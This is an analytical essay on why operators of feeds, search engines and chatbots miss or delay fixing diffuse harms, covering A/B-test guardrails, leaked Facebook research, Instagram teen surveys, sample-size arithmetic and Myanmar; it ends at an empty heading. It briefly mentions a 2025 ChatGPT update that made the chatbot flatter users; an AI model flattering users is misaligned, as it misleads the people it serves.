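# Why operators fail to intervene when deployed optimizers cause diffuse harm

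## The operator's task and why diffuse harm makes it hard

Companies that run feeds, search engines, ad systems and chatbots adjust them constantly, usually to raise some number such as daily visits or revenue. Now and then an adjustment breaks the service, and staff find out within minutes. Other adjustments leave the service running but make many users slightly worse off, or a few scattered users much worse off. Some companies have been late to notice this kind of harm and slow to act on it once they did.

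Companies can respond quickly to outages because the signal is clear. On 18 November 2025 a bad configuration file began crashing software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the first errors appeared at 11:28, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, engineers began investigating at 11:32, and an incident call started at 11:35. The repair took about three hours, partly because the team at first suspected an attack. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) quotes Google's report that its engineers started work within two minutes, found the cause within ten and finished rolling out the off switch within forty. When a traffic-routing mistake locked some people out of ChatGPT on 14 July 2026, OpenAI restored the service in about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).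 By contrast, the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter its users, caused no errors or timeouts for such monitoring to detect.

Intervention is slow even when the harm is mild and the company badly wants to fix it. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes that worsened its programming assistant, Claude Code, for different groups of users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the complaints as hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback, and neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic undid or repaired the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days. It also had users who could post specific, reproducible examples of what had gone wrong, which is not possible for someone whose feed has grown a little angrier.

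### Optimizers, operators and targets

A deployed optimizer is a system in public use that staff or software repeatedly adjust to raise a chosen number. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. The definition of a deployed optimizer includes the people who adjust the system, so it covers both a feed whose ranking model retrains itself and a search engine that engineers tune by hand. In both, changes that raise the number tend to be kept.

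That number is the target metric, and the operator tunes its system to raise it and rewards its teams for doing so. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses the industry's term "north star" and gives long-term user retention and revenue as examples. On social platforms the target has often been some measure of engagement, such as time spent, comments, shares or daily visits. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe platforms' ranking algorithms as largely choosing items predicted to draw views, clicks and watch time. Operators sometimes change the target, as Facebook did in 2018 when it retuned its feed around comments, reactions and shares.

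Diffuse harm is either slight harm to each of many people or serious harm to a few people scattered among many, so no single event reveals it.

### Slight for many, serious for few

A Facebook experiment shows how small an effect on each person can be. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of people in a test covering 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, found that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. That is 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ from one another. The researchers argued that an effect twenty times smaller would still have affected hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.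 Word counts are a crude measure of mood, so the result is better evidence of what people wrote than of how they felt. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

In the other, much longer experiment, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Their alternative rankings lowered hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical person by about one percentile. This was an improvement, but it indicates how far months of different ranking may shift an average person, for better or worse. They found no effect on several other outcomes, including well-being.

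Shifts this small can still do serious damage to the people at the extreme of a distribution. Suppose the worst-off 1% on some scale are past the point where harm begins, scores follow a bell curve, and a ranking change pushes everyone 0.027 standard deviations the wrong way. The share past that point rises from 1% to about 1.07%. Among the more than three billion people Meta (2026) says its code serves, that would be roughly two million extra people, none of whom could tell that the ranking change had caused their harm.

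A few users can also be seriously harmed without any general shift among users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week (700 per million) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These estimates include people in distress for any reason and don't measure how many of them the chatbot made worse.

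Even finding these people is difficult. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, then among a million users, of whom 100 are true cases, it flags 99 of those cases and about 10,000 people who are fine. In a later account of the same work, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can also be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

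### How a platform changes its product

A change usually starts as a team's idea, such as a new signal for the ranking model or a different weight on comments. Engineers build it and run an A/B test, turning the change on for a randomly chosen group of users while a comparison group keeps the old version. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck was probably caused by the change.

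Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes how the company tests changes to its search engine. Google usually starts by showing a change to 0.1% of people. Analysts compare this trial group with a control group on what they click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click a result. Engineers and search analysts, with legal and privacy experts, then study the data in a launch review and approve or reject the change. In 2023 Google ran 16,871 live experiments and made 4,781 launches, or about 13 launches a day.

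At that pace companies lean on written rules. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a strict one: ship the change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly "non-inferior". A guardrail is a limit on how far a change may move a second metric, and non-inferior means that the data rule out a loss bigger than some margin fixed beforehand. If $L$ stands for the lower end of the confidence interval around a measured effect $\delta$, and $m_g$ for the margin on guardrail $g$, the rule is

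$$L(\delta_s) > 0 \text{ for some success metric } s, \quad \text{and} \quad L(\delta_g) > -m_g \text{ for every guardrail } g.$$

A harm that none of these metrics tracks cannot stop a launch under this rule. Losses within the allowed margins also add up. If a hundred launches each reduce something users value by 0.1%, together they reduce it by nearly 10%, and every one of them can pass. An operator can also use a guardrail to limit how much a safety fix may reduce revenue or engagement, rather than to protect users.

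Real reviews are looser. *AgentX* (2026), from a team at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a process that combines several business objectives into one "lifetime value" score, so one bad indicator doesn't necessarily block a change. Severe deterioration blocks a launch, but if the deterioration is moderate, human reviewers can approve the change when the gain is large enough. AI agents, meaning AI systems that act in other systems with little supervision, now do much of the work at Kuaishou, from proposing changes to writing the code and judging the tests. In three weeks, three of these agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes and raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%.

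Operators keep monitoring a model after launch, but often with the same metrics they used to decide whether to launch it. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for Facebook's news feed from 2016 to 2018, said his engineers discarded a model if it reduced engagement too much and otherwise deployed it. He said they also got notifications every few days when metrics such as likes or comments were down.

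A well-run A/B test can miss rare harm even when analysts look for it. Suppose a serious harm affects one user in 10,000 during a trial, and a change makes it 20% more common. With 100,000 people in each group, the analysts should expect about 10 cases without the change and 12 with it, and chance often produces a gap that large. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require more than four million people in each group, and the analysts would also need a way to recognise every case.

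The largest platforms have enough users to detect small effects, so an effect's size alone is a weak excuse for missing it. Meta's FBDetect tool finds drops in server performance as small as 0.005%, and Meta then tries to trace each one to a particular code or configuration change. The tool monitors around 800,000 data series, including processor load, memory use and delay (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *FBDetect*). The comparison somewhat overstates the critics' case, because software can read a processor's load at any moment and nobody can measure loneliness or a false belief that way. Still, it shows that a company can detect a tiny effect in very noisy data once it has built the instrument.

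### Who has to act

In an outage, the engineer who sees the alarm can often reverse the change immediately. Responding to diffuse harm tends to involve more people. Product teams own the features and propose most changes, and growth teams try to increase how many people use the service and how often they return. Both are usually accountable for the target metric. An integrity team works to reduce harmful content and conduct, but it commonly needs a product team's consent to change the product. Researchers, who may be data scientists or social scientists running surveys and interviews, produce much of the evidence of harm but control none of the code. Lawyers advise on what the company may launch and how a written finding might hurt it in court. Executives set the targets and settle disputes.

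To stop a diffuse harm, these people between them have to complete six steps:

1. Measure the harm, which means deciding what counts as a case and then counting.
2. Establish the cause, by showing that the system produces the harm or makes it worse, and that users did not simply bring it with them.
3. Report the finding upward to someone with the power to act.
4. Decide whether to act, and how much engagement or revenue to give up.
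5. Change the system.
6. Check that the harm fell, and that it stays down after later launches.

An operator can intervene before it has confirmed the cause of a harm. At 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software, half an hour before they were confident of the cause. An operator can likewise roll back a suspect ranking change, if it is willing to give up the change's benefits on suspicion alone.

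OpenAI's published procedure for sensitive conversations has five steps: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risks, and keep measuring. It has no separate step for establishing the cause, reporting to management, or deciding whether to intervene. That is reasonable for a team that has already been told to intervene, but much can go wrong before that point.

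### Five explanations for failure

When an operator stops a harm late or not at all, outsiders tend to settle early on one explanation. At least five are possible, and the company's internal records would look different under each.

- The operator did not know. Nobody inside had measured the harm. An internal study that predates the company's supposed discovery would sink this explanation.
- It could not prove it. Staff suspected the system but could not separate its effect from everything else in users' lives. The records should then contain real disputes over evidence, and ideally some attempts at an experiment.
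- It did not hear it. Researchers had the finding, and it reached decision-makers late, watered down or not at all.
- It chose otherwise. Decision-makers had the finding and kept the system as it was. This need not be wicked, since a fix that spares a few people can take something worthwhile from many others, but it does require that somebody weighed the two.
- It tried and failed. The company shipped a fix that did not work, or that a later launch undid.

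The explanations differ in their remedies as much as in their predictions. Better measurement would help a company that did not know about the harm, but would do little if the company knew and chose not to act. The explanations also overlap. A company that declines to pay for a study can later say truthfully that it did not know, even though it chose not to find out. One organisation can also fail in different ways almost at once. Of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code, one contained a bug that human reviewers and automated tests missed. Another was a deliberate trade of intelligence for speed, made after the company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting.

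People who know what caused a problem may still not fix it. Before Meta gave AI agents the job of repairing server slowdowns, its engineers could already trace a slowdown to the exact code change that caused it. They either reversed the change, which delayed their other work, or ignored the slowdown and let the servers use more resources than they needed.

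## Reading leaks, testimony and court records

Outsiders can rarely tell these explanations apart without a company's internal records. They see such records when an employee leaks them, when a lawsuit forces the company to disclose them, or when the company publishes them itself. In each case, someone with a stake in the outcome has chosen which records to show.

### The Facebook Papers

The best-known leak came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021). The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on her documents in September 2021. According to *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021), Haugen's side made disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and gave Congress redacted copies, which a group of news organisations then obtained.

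In November 2021 someone anonymously sent about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents from the leak, dating from 2016 onward, to the Public Interest Tech Lab at Harvard Kennedy School. The lab turned them into FBarchive, a searchable collection that has been open since 18 October 2023 to anyone who registers for a free account. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, the lab hid the names of junior staff and added a glossary of Facebook's jargon. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper by Harvard researchers who used the archive, counts 19 internal studies on teenagers' health among the SEC disclosures, with 70 separate recommendations. The paper describes the press coverage of those studies as incomplete.

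Meta had some influence over the archive, though apparently not much. According to Bajak (2023), in *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*, Meta asked for more than 800 redactions and the Harvard team made about 160, nearly all to hide the names of low-level employees or outsiders. The scholar, Joan Donovan, says Harvard dismantled her team as it began work on the papers, around the time a foundation run by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife gave the university $500 million. The Kennedy School denies any donor interference. The dispute is about who got to study the papers and gives no reason to doubt their contents.

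Facebook objected mainly that the leak was a curated sample from millions of documents, and it repeatedly pointed out that Haugen had not worked directly on many of the problems she described. Both points are fair. A leaker who is looking for harm will bring out more studies that found it, so nobody can tell from the leak what share of Facebook's research was alarming. Where Haugen had no part in the work, her testimony adds little to the documents. But Facebook did run the leaked studies, and it has always been free to publish the documents that would give the missing context.

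A more awkward problem is that many of the leaked documents are conversations rather than research. They come from Workplace, the staff message board, as New America's *Meta's Missteps* notes. In March 2021, for example, Instagram researchers posted a proposal to show users less celebrity content about fashion and beauty, and a colleague questioned it in the comments. By quoting only the proposal or only the comment, a writer could present Facebook as eager to cut such content or determined to keep it.

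Careful readers of the papers can reach different conclusions. In a test called Project Daisy, the company hid the number of "likes" on other people's posts. The Journal's reporters concluded that this hadn't improved life for teenagers, because a slide showed no change in overall measures of well-being. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* credits the same project with positive effects on teenagers' well-being, because those who tried it reported good effects on themselves and others. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only one summary would be misled.

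### Briefs, witnesses and judges

In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. Lawyers then quote the lines that best support their case in their briefs, sometimes while the documents are still under seal. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* describes one such brief, from a federal case that school districts and state attorneys general brought against several social media companies. The brief quotes a chat message in which a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug. The message is decent evidence of what one employee thought, or at least wrote to a colleague, but poor evidence that Instagram acts like a drug.

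According to the plaintiffs in the same brief, Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use in 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use in 55%, but the company's published research put problematic use at no more than 3.1% of US users. Previn Warren, a lead lawyer for the plaintiffs, called this a lie. It may have been, but leaving out the "mild" category could also be defensible if it included people with nothing much wrong. A reader would need the study's definitions to judge, and the brief cited documents that were still sealed.

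Courts sometimes release more of the context. In August 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the "collaborator" and "viewer" metadata for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. This metadata should help establish who worked on a document and who opened it, which matters when the proposed explanation for inaction is that executives never heard about the harm.

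At trial, the other side can produce the rest of a document and cross-examine the witness who describes it. But testimony is only as reliable as the witness's knowledge of events. When New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children, the court heard from Arturo Béjar, who had run a safety engineering team at Facebook until 2015 and later advised Instagram, and who could describe what he saw there. Damon McCoy, an expert witness, testified that people inside Meta regarded endless scrolling and autoplay as "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. McCoy was under oath, but he had no first-hand knowledge of what those people thought, so his claim depends on the internal documents behind it.

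Executives' testimony about their own motives needs similar care. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers in a recorded deposition asked Zuckerberg about image filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery, and he replied that he had not found the anecdotal examples to be clear evidence of harm. His answer is good evidence of the reason he gives now, but an email from the week of the decision would be better evidence of what motivated him at the time.

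The First Judicial District Court decided the New Mexico case in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge numbered the findings and cited the exhibit or testimony behind most of them, so readers can trace their basis. Some findings depend on the judge's choice between experts. Meta's witnesses testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. The judge thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred the state's witnesses, who had weighed the evidence as a whole. The legal test for causation may also be looser than a scientist's. Under the state's jury instruction, a cause "need not be the only explanation" and can work in combination with others. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

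### Companies' own accounts

A company that writes its own post-mortem is the only party with all the logs, and it chooses which ones to discuss. Its statements are most believable where they embarrass it. Anthropic's admission that it knowingly traded some of Claude Code's intelligence for speed is stronger evidence than its remark that users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. The remark may well be true, but a company that had been slow to respond would also have reason to make it.

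### What never reaches the record

Meta dominates the public record partly because it studied its users and wrote down what it found. In a 2021 email that a court later unsealed, written after the Journal's story on Instagram, Zuckerberg observed that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and suggested that Meta might do less such research, 9to5Mac reports. A company that did less research would have fewer documents to leak and would look better, whatever its products did to people. A shortage of documents about another company therefore doesn't show that its products are safe. The lawsuits also bias the record towards harms to children, because those are what the plaintiffs are suing over.

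Successful interventions are even scarcer in these records. If a team notices that a ranking change is making people miserable and reverses it within the week, nobody has much reason to leak the story or sue. In most of the recorded cases, something went wrong for long enough to make somebody angry. Readers can learn a lot from these cases about how operators fail, but can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

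### "One in three teen girls"

In November 2019 researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owned, shared a slide deck with colleagues. One of its headlines was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) quoted it in the Wall Street Journal, in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. Facebook replied within two weeks of the article, and on 29 September 2021 it published the deck with a note beside each slide.

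According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person surveyed answered yes-or-no questions about six painful experiences, picked at random from a list of 22. The questions covered whether they had been through each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes at least once then got further questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

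So the percentage described only girls who had already reported a body image problem and then happened to be asked about it. Fewer than 150 girls across six countries met both conditions. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22% of them said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it had no impact, which leaves 32.5% who said it made things worse. If half of all teenage girls had such problems (a made-up figure), "one in three" would become about one in six of all teenage girls.

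The sample was small enough to matter. For 150 girls chosen perfectly at random, the 95% margin of error on that 32.5% would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{150}} \approx 0.075,$$

or 7.5 percentage points, which puts the true figure anywhere between 25% and 40%. The gap between "worse" and "better" is 10.5 points, with a margin of almost 12, so even that could be luck. And the girls were not a random sample. Facebook's notes concede that the researchers made no correction for who chose to answer or for how the survey steered people to the follow-up questions. The steering could have cut either way. A girl who reported several problems got questions about only one of them, so the body image figures may under-represent the girls who were struggling most.

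Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, complained that the Journal had not made clear that the figure left out girls without body image problems. The Journal's sentence did say that the slide summarised research about girls "who experience the issues", but Facebook's own researchers had left this qualification out of the slide's headline. Raychoudhury also stressed, correctly, that most of the affected girls reported either an improvement or no impact, but 78% of them reported no improvement.

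In its notes, Facebook called the headline's causal language "myopic" because the survey had only asked people to judge Instagram's effect on themselves, with nothing to compare their answers against. This criticism of the method is right. Facebook also claimed in one note that the research was never meant to measure how common these problems were, which contradicts the objectives printed on the slide. The company wrote this two years later, in the middle of a scandal, so the researchers' 2019 wording is better evidence of their aims, even if the survey could not have achieved them.

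Several facts hold on either reading. About a third of a small, unrepresentative group of girls with body image problems said Instagram made them worse. Body image was the only one of the twelve issues on the slide for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Facebook acknowledges in its notes that it is an important issue for users. These facts don't establish that Instagram caused the harm, or in how many girls, but they do show that Instagram's researchers warned their colleagues in November 2019, in blunt causal terms. Wells and colleagues report that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited the company's research on teenagers. The slide is thus weak evidence of Instagram's effect on girls but strong evidence of what Facebook's staff had heard. It was also a good reason to run a better study, and by 2021 the company was surveying tens of thousands of people and matching their answers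 to what they had seen on Instagram.

### Grading a claim

Six labels cover most of this evidence.

- Allegation: somebody asserts it, and the public can see neither a document nor sworn evidence. A lawyer's paraphrase of a sealed exhibit belongs here, and so does a company's unsupported statement in its own favour.
- Quoted document: a brief or news story reproduces some of the words. The words are probably real, but their context is unknown.
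- Full document: anyone can read the whole thing, apart from redacted names. This settles what the author wrote, though not whether the author was right or whether anyone senior agreed.
- Sworn testimony: a witness gives evidence under oath. It is strong on what the witness saw or did, and weaker on motives and on other people's documents.
- Court finding: a judge or jury decided the point after hearing both sides. On a scientific question it is no better than the experts behind it, and a higher court may overturn it.
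- Company admission: the company concedes something that hurts it. This is usually the safest ground for a plain fact.

Each claim should be labeled by the evidence that directly supports it, even if a more authoritative source repeats it. In the New Mexico findings, for example, the judge cites a 2020 chat message in which a Meta employee blamed one feature, People You May Know, for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors. It is a court finding that the employee wrote this, but the 80% figure should still be labeled as coming from a quoted document, since the judge does not explain how the employee arrived at it.

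## Measuring harm that the usual metrics miss

In 2021, Meta's own researchers estimated that about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances within a week. Meta could not have learned this from the number it usually cites when people complain about harm.

That number is prevalence, the share of content views that go to material breaking the platform's written rules. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook safety engineer who later advised Instagram, criticised it in sworn testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He said Meta brings up prevalence whenever reports of harm come to light (Béjar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). Prevalence is useful for measuring rule-breaking because it gives more weight to posts with more views, and staff can track it from month to month without asking users anything.

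Prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking content, makes almost any harm look tiny. Suppose each teenager looks at 2,000 items a week (a made-up figure) and 13% of teenagers receive one unwanted sexual message that week. Even if every such message broke a rule and the count covered private messages, prevalence would be 0.13/2,000, or 0.0065%. Both percentages would be accurate, but people would be much more likely to worry about the 13%.

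Prevalence also leaves out whatever the rules allow. Before 2015, Béjar's team found that well over 90% of the problems users reported broke no rule. In half of the cases teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. When Béjar's daughter was 16, she posted about cars on Instagram and got a comment telling her to get back to the kitchen. It upset her deeply, but by her father's account it came nowhere near breaking a rule. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023) describes Facebook's research on data from 2018, in which two in five users had a bad experience in any given week. Those users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules.

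### Asking the users

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers asked users directly about bad experiences in a survey called BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework). Their slide deck, Instagram (2024), later became a court exhibit. The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* gives the sample as "238,00" users, presumably 238,000. Each person answered questions about five issues picked at random from 22, and could say that each had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. The "longer ago" option helps keep earlier events out of the seven-day count. Facebook's internal page on an older survey, called TRIPS, explains that people tend to include earlier events when researchers ask only about the past week.

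In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. Béjar describes this as 51% of users having a "bad or harmful experience". This exaggerates the finding, because the 22 issues in the survey included seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. Seeing too many ads ranked first when the researchers multiplied the share of people who had each problem by how often they had it. However, nobody answered questions about all 22 issues, so the share who had experienced at least one was almost certainly higher than 51.6%.

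The figures for particular harms are more useful, though the researchers got some of them wrong at first. They initially gave Béjar 24.4% as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances, and later revised it to 13%. The first figure had the wrong denominator. As Béjar explains in his notes, it was a percentage of those in the age group who had reported some bad experience, rather than of everyone in it. According to the deck, 54.1% of the age group had reported one, so the correction is easy to reproduce:

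$$0.244 \times 0.541 \approx 0.132.$$

The same multiplication would lower the bullying figure from 21.8% to about 12%, and the share who felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts from 39.4% to about 21%. The 21% fits the deck's separate figures for girls (27.4%) and boys (14.6%). Béjar's Senate testimony gives the correction only for sexual advances.

Other errors are harder to correct. Age was the last question, so the researchers knew it only for the 67.5% of people who finished, who may have differed from those who gave up. The youngest age group began at 13, so the survey did not count any younger children on Instagram. Ortutay (2026), in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, reports that Béjar used that phrase when describing the company's attitude to under-13s to a jury. Meta rejects the states' claims in that case.

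Asking only about the past week makes events easier to remember, but it doesn't show how many teenagers are affected over longer periods. If 13% receive unwanted advances each week, the share affected over four weeks is still 13% if they are always the same teenagers, but about 43% if each week's targets are a new random draw.

Meta's spokesperson told The Record that "user perception surveys" were one part of the company's safety work and had led to new features, such as a warning before someone posts a potentially offensive comment. The spokesperson did not dispute the 13% in that statement, but the word "perception" hints at the defence that users' answers may not match what a trained reviewer would find. In 2021, Raychoudhury offered a related defence when discussing the company's earlier research on teenagers, saying that internal slides highlight the worst results because the researchers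 are looking for things to improve.

The "perception" defence works better for some harms than for others. Reviewers are better judges of misinformation than survey respondents, because someone who believes a false story will not report having seen one. But the recipient of a sexual advance is the one who knows whether it was unwanted. Even if the survey had overstated the problem by a factor of two, one in fifteen of these teenagers would still have been receiving such advances every week.

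### Fifty-one reports and one removal

Without a survey, a company mostly has to wait for complaints. Béjar testified that 1% of the people who had a bad experience reported the content, and that 2% of those got it taken down. Out of 10,000 Instagram users, 5,100 have a bad experience in a given week, so about 51 report it and one gets the content removed. A manager who looked only at removals would think the service had almost no problems.

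The 1% and 2% figures are less reliable than the survey results. Béjar gave them in his 2021 email to executives without showing how they were derived, and many of the 5,100 people had no post to report because their bad experience was something like an app crash. But even if ten times as many people complained, the complaints would still miss 90% of bad experiences.

The number of complaints also depends on what the reporting form lets users report. As of September 2023, Béjar could find no way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances, so a count of such reports would have been near zero however many advances minors received. *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023) describes being able to report unwanted contact as the first step towards discouraging it.

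Béjar says his team at Facebook redesigned the reporting process for 13- and 14-year-olds, and the share who completed it rose from 11% to 82%. Those figures may overstate the effect of better wording. When the team randomly assigned young users to an old or a new form in late 2012, 77% completed the old form and 80% completed the new one, though these may not be the versions Béjar had in mind.

### How many users a test needs

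Suppose Instagram had tracked these harms in every A/B test. The number of users it would need in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference the analysts want to detect and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when the change does nothing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. For a harm that a user either suffers or doesn't, with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. For time spent, assume that the standard deviation equals the mean.

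| What the analysts track | Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 1% | 157,000 |
| A common harm, from survey answers | 13% to 14% | 18,300 |
| A rare harm, with every case visible | 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 | 1.64 million |
| The same rare harm, when 1% answer a survey | 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 | 164 million |

Common harms are easy to measure. Instagram's researchers made their survey large enough to detect a one-point difference between two groups of users, so it had the statistical power to track unwanted advances.

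Groups of 157,000 users are large enough to detect a 1% gain in time spent, but detecting a 10% rise in a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users takes groups more than ten times as large. The launch review therefore shows the gain in time spent but not the rise in harm. On a service with a billion users, that rise means 100,000 more people harmed. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic, since OpenAI's estimates of the share of its users in crisis are of the same order of magnitude.

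For a rare harm, the formula simplifies to about $16/(pr^2)$, where $r$ is the proportional rise. The number of users needed doubles if the harm is half as common and quadruples if the rise is half as large. Google usually starts search trials with 0.1% of users, which for a product with a billion users is only a million people.

The survey row is also optimistic, because its figures hold only if the 1% who answer resemble everyone else. People in a crisis may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, and inviting more people would not correct this bias.

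### Slow harms and harms to other people

Extra clicks appear on the first day of a test, but damage to someone's sleep or body image may take months to appear. If the damage builds up steadily, it is 1/26 as large after two weeks as after a year. Because $n$ grows with $1/\delta^2$, detecting it at two weeks takes $26^2 = 676$ times as many users as detecting it at a year. A company that decides on launches after two weeks will tend to miss such harms even with very large test groups.

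An A/B test also assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have, which is often false on a social network. Suppose a new feature makes it easier to message strangers, and the people who have it send 20% more unwanted messages. If half the users have the feature and the messages reach both groups equally, each group receives 10% more of them. The test would therefore measure no difference between the groups in unwanted messages received, although a full launch would increase them by 20%.

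This example is close to what the BEEF respondents described. Of those who had received unwanted sexual advances, 93.8% did not know the sender, and 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages. A company can reduce the measurement problem by switching a feature on for whole regions and comparing them with regions where it is off. But there are far fewer regions than users, so the comparison is much less precise.

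### Myanmar before 2018

In 2017 a military crackdown in Myanmar drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Facebook was the only website many people in Myanmar used, and it carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya. Comparing groups of Facebook users would not have captured the worst harm, because it fell on people whether or not they used Facebook. Facebook could at least have monitored the posts that were spreading, but it had hardly anyone who could read them.

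According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million users in Myanmar. English-speaking reviewers in Manila handled posts from Myanmar, and when they could not read a post, they said so and left it to Facebook. The form for reporting posts was at first in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak.

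Facebook's software had trouble interpreting Burmese because over 90% of phones in Myanmar displayed text with Zawgyi, a local system incompatible with the international standard. Reuters found a post urging readers to kill every Muslim they saw. Facebook's translation tool had rendered it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech. It then removed the translation feature, as The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018) recounts.

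Facebook has admitted that user complaints were a poor guide to harm in Myanmar. In *Update on Myanmar*, Su (2018) writes that users reported little bad content in Burmese, and blames the reporting tools, font problems and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. A count of complaints would have made Myanmar look much calmer than it was.

Facebook's figures for its progress in Myanmar also leave out the hate speech it missed. In the last quarter of 2017, its systems and staff found 13% of the hate speech it removed there, and users reported the rest. Facebook's share rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, puts it at 63% of about 64,000 items in the third quarter. Facebook had clearly got better at finding hate speech. But these are shares of what it removed, so the last figure would be 63% whether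 those 64,000 items were nearly all the hate speech in Myanmar or a tenth of it. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still online, some of them six years old.

Facebook knew of harm in Myanmar because activists and researchers had been bringing it examples for years. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, dates their warnings back to 2012. Facebook had not counted the cases, partly because it had not hired people who could. BSR considered the link between posts and violence "not fully understood", and recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar and publish separate figures for the country. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the assessment as anodyne.

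Later findings suggest that even fluent reviewers would have missed part of the problem. The UN's investigators for Myanmar concluded that the military had secretly run a network of Facebook pages that spread hate speech during the 2017 violence (Koumjian, 2024, *Reports on Myanmar Military's Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign and Myanmar Authorities' Failure*). The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that the investigators examined 43 pages. A reviewer who judges one post at a time cannot see that dozens of pages share an owner. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that content that doesn't mention the victims may also help cause violence.

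Outsiders still can't count the harmful posts on a platform themselves. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar followed 232 hateful Facebook posts that its researchers found between August 2025 and July 2026. Over half disappeared before the group reported them, and over a third were still up after it reported the rest. The group warns that its sample is not representative, because platforms publish no country-level data on harmful content.

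### What adequate measurement would have taken

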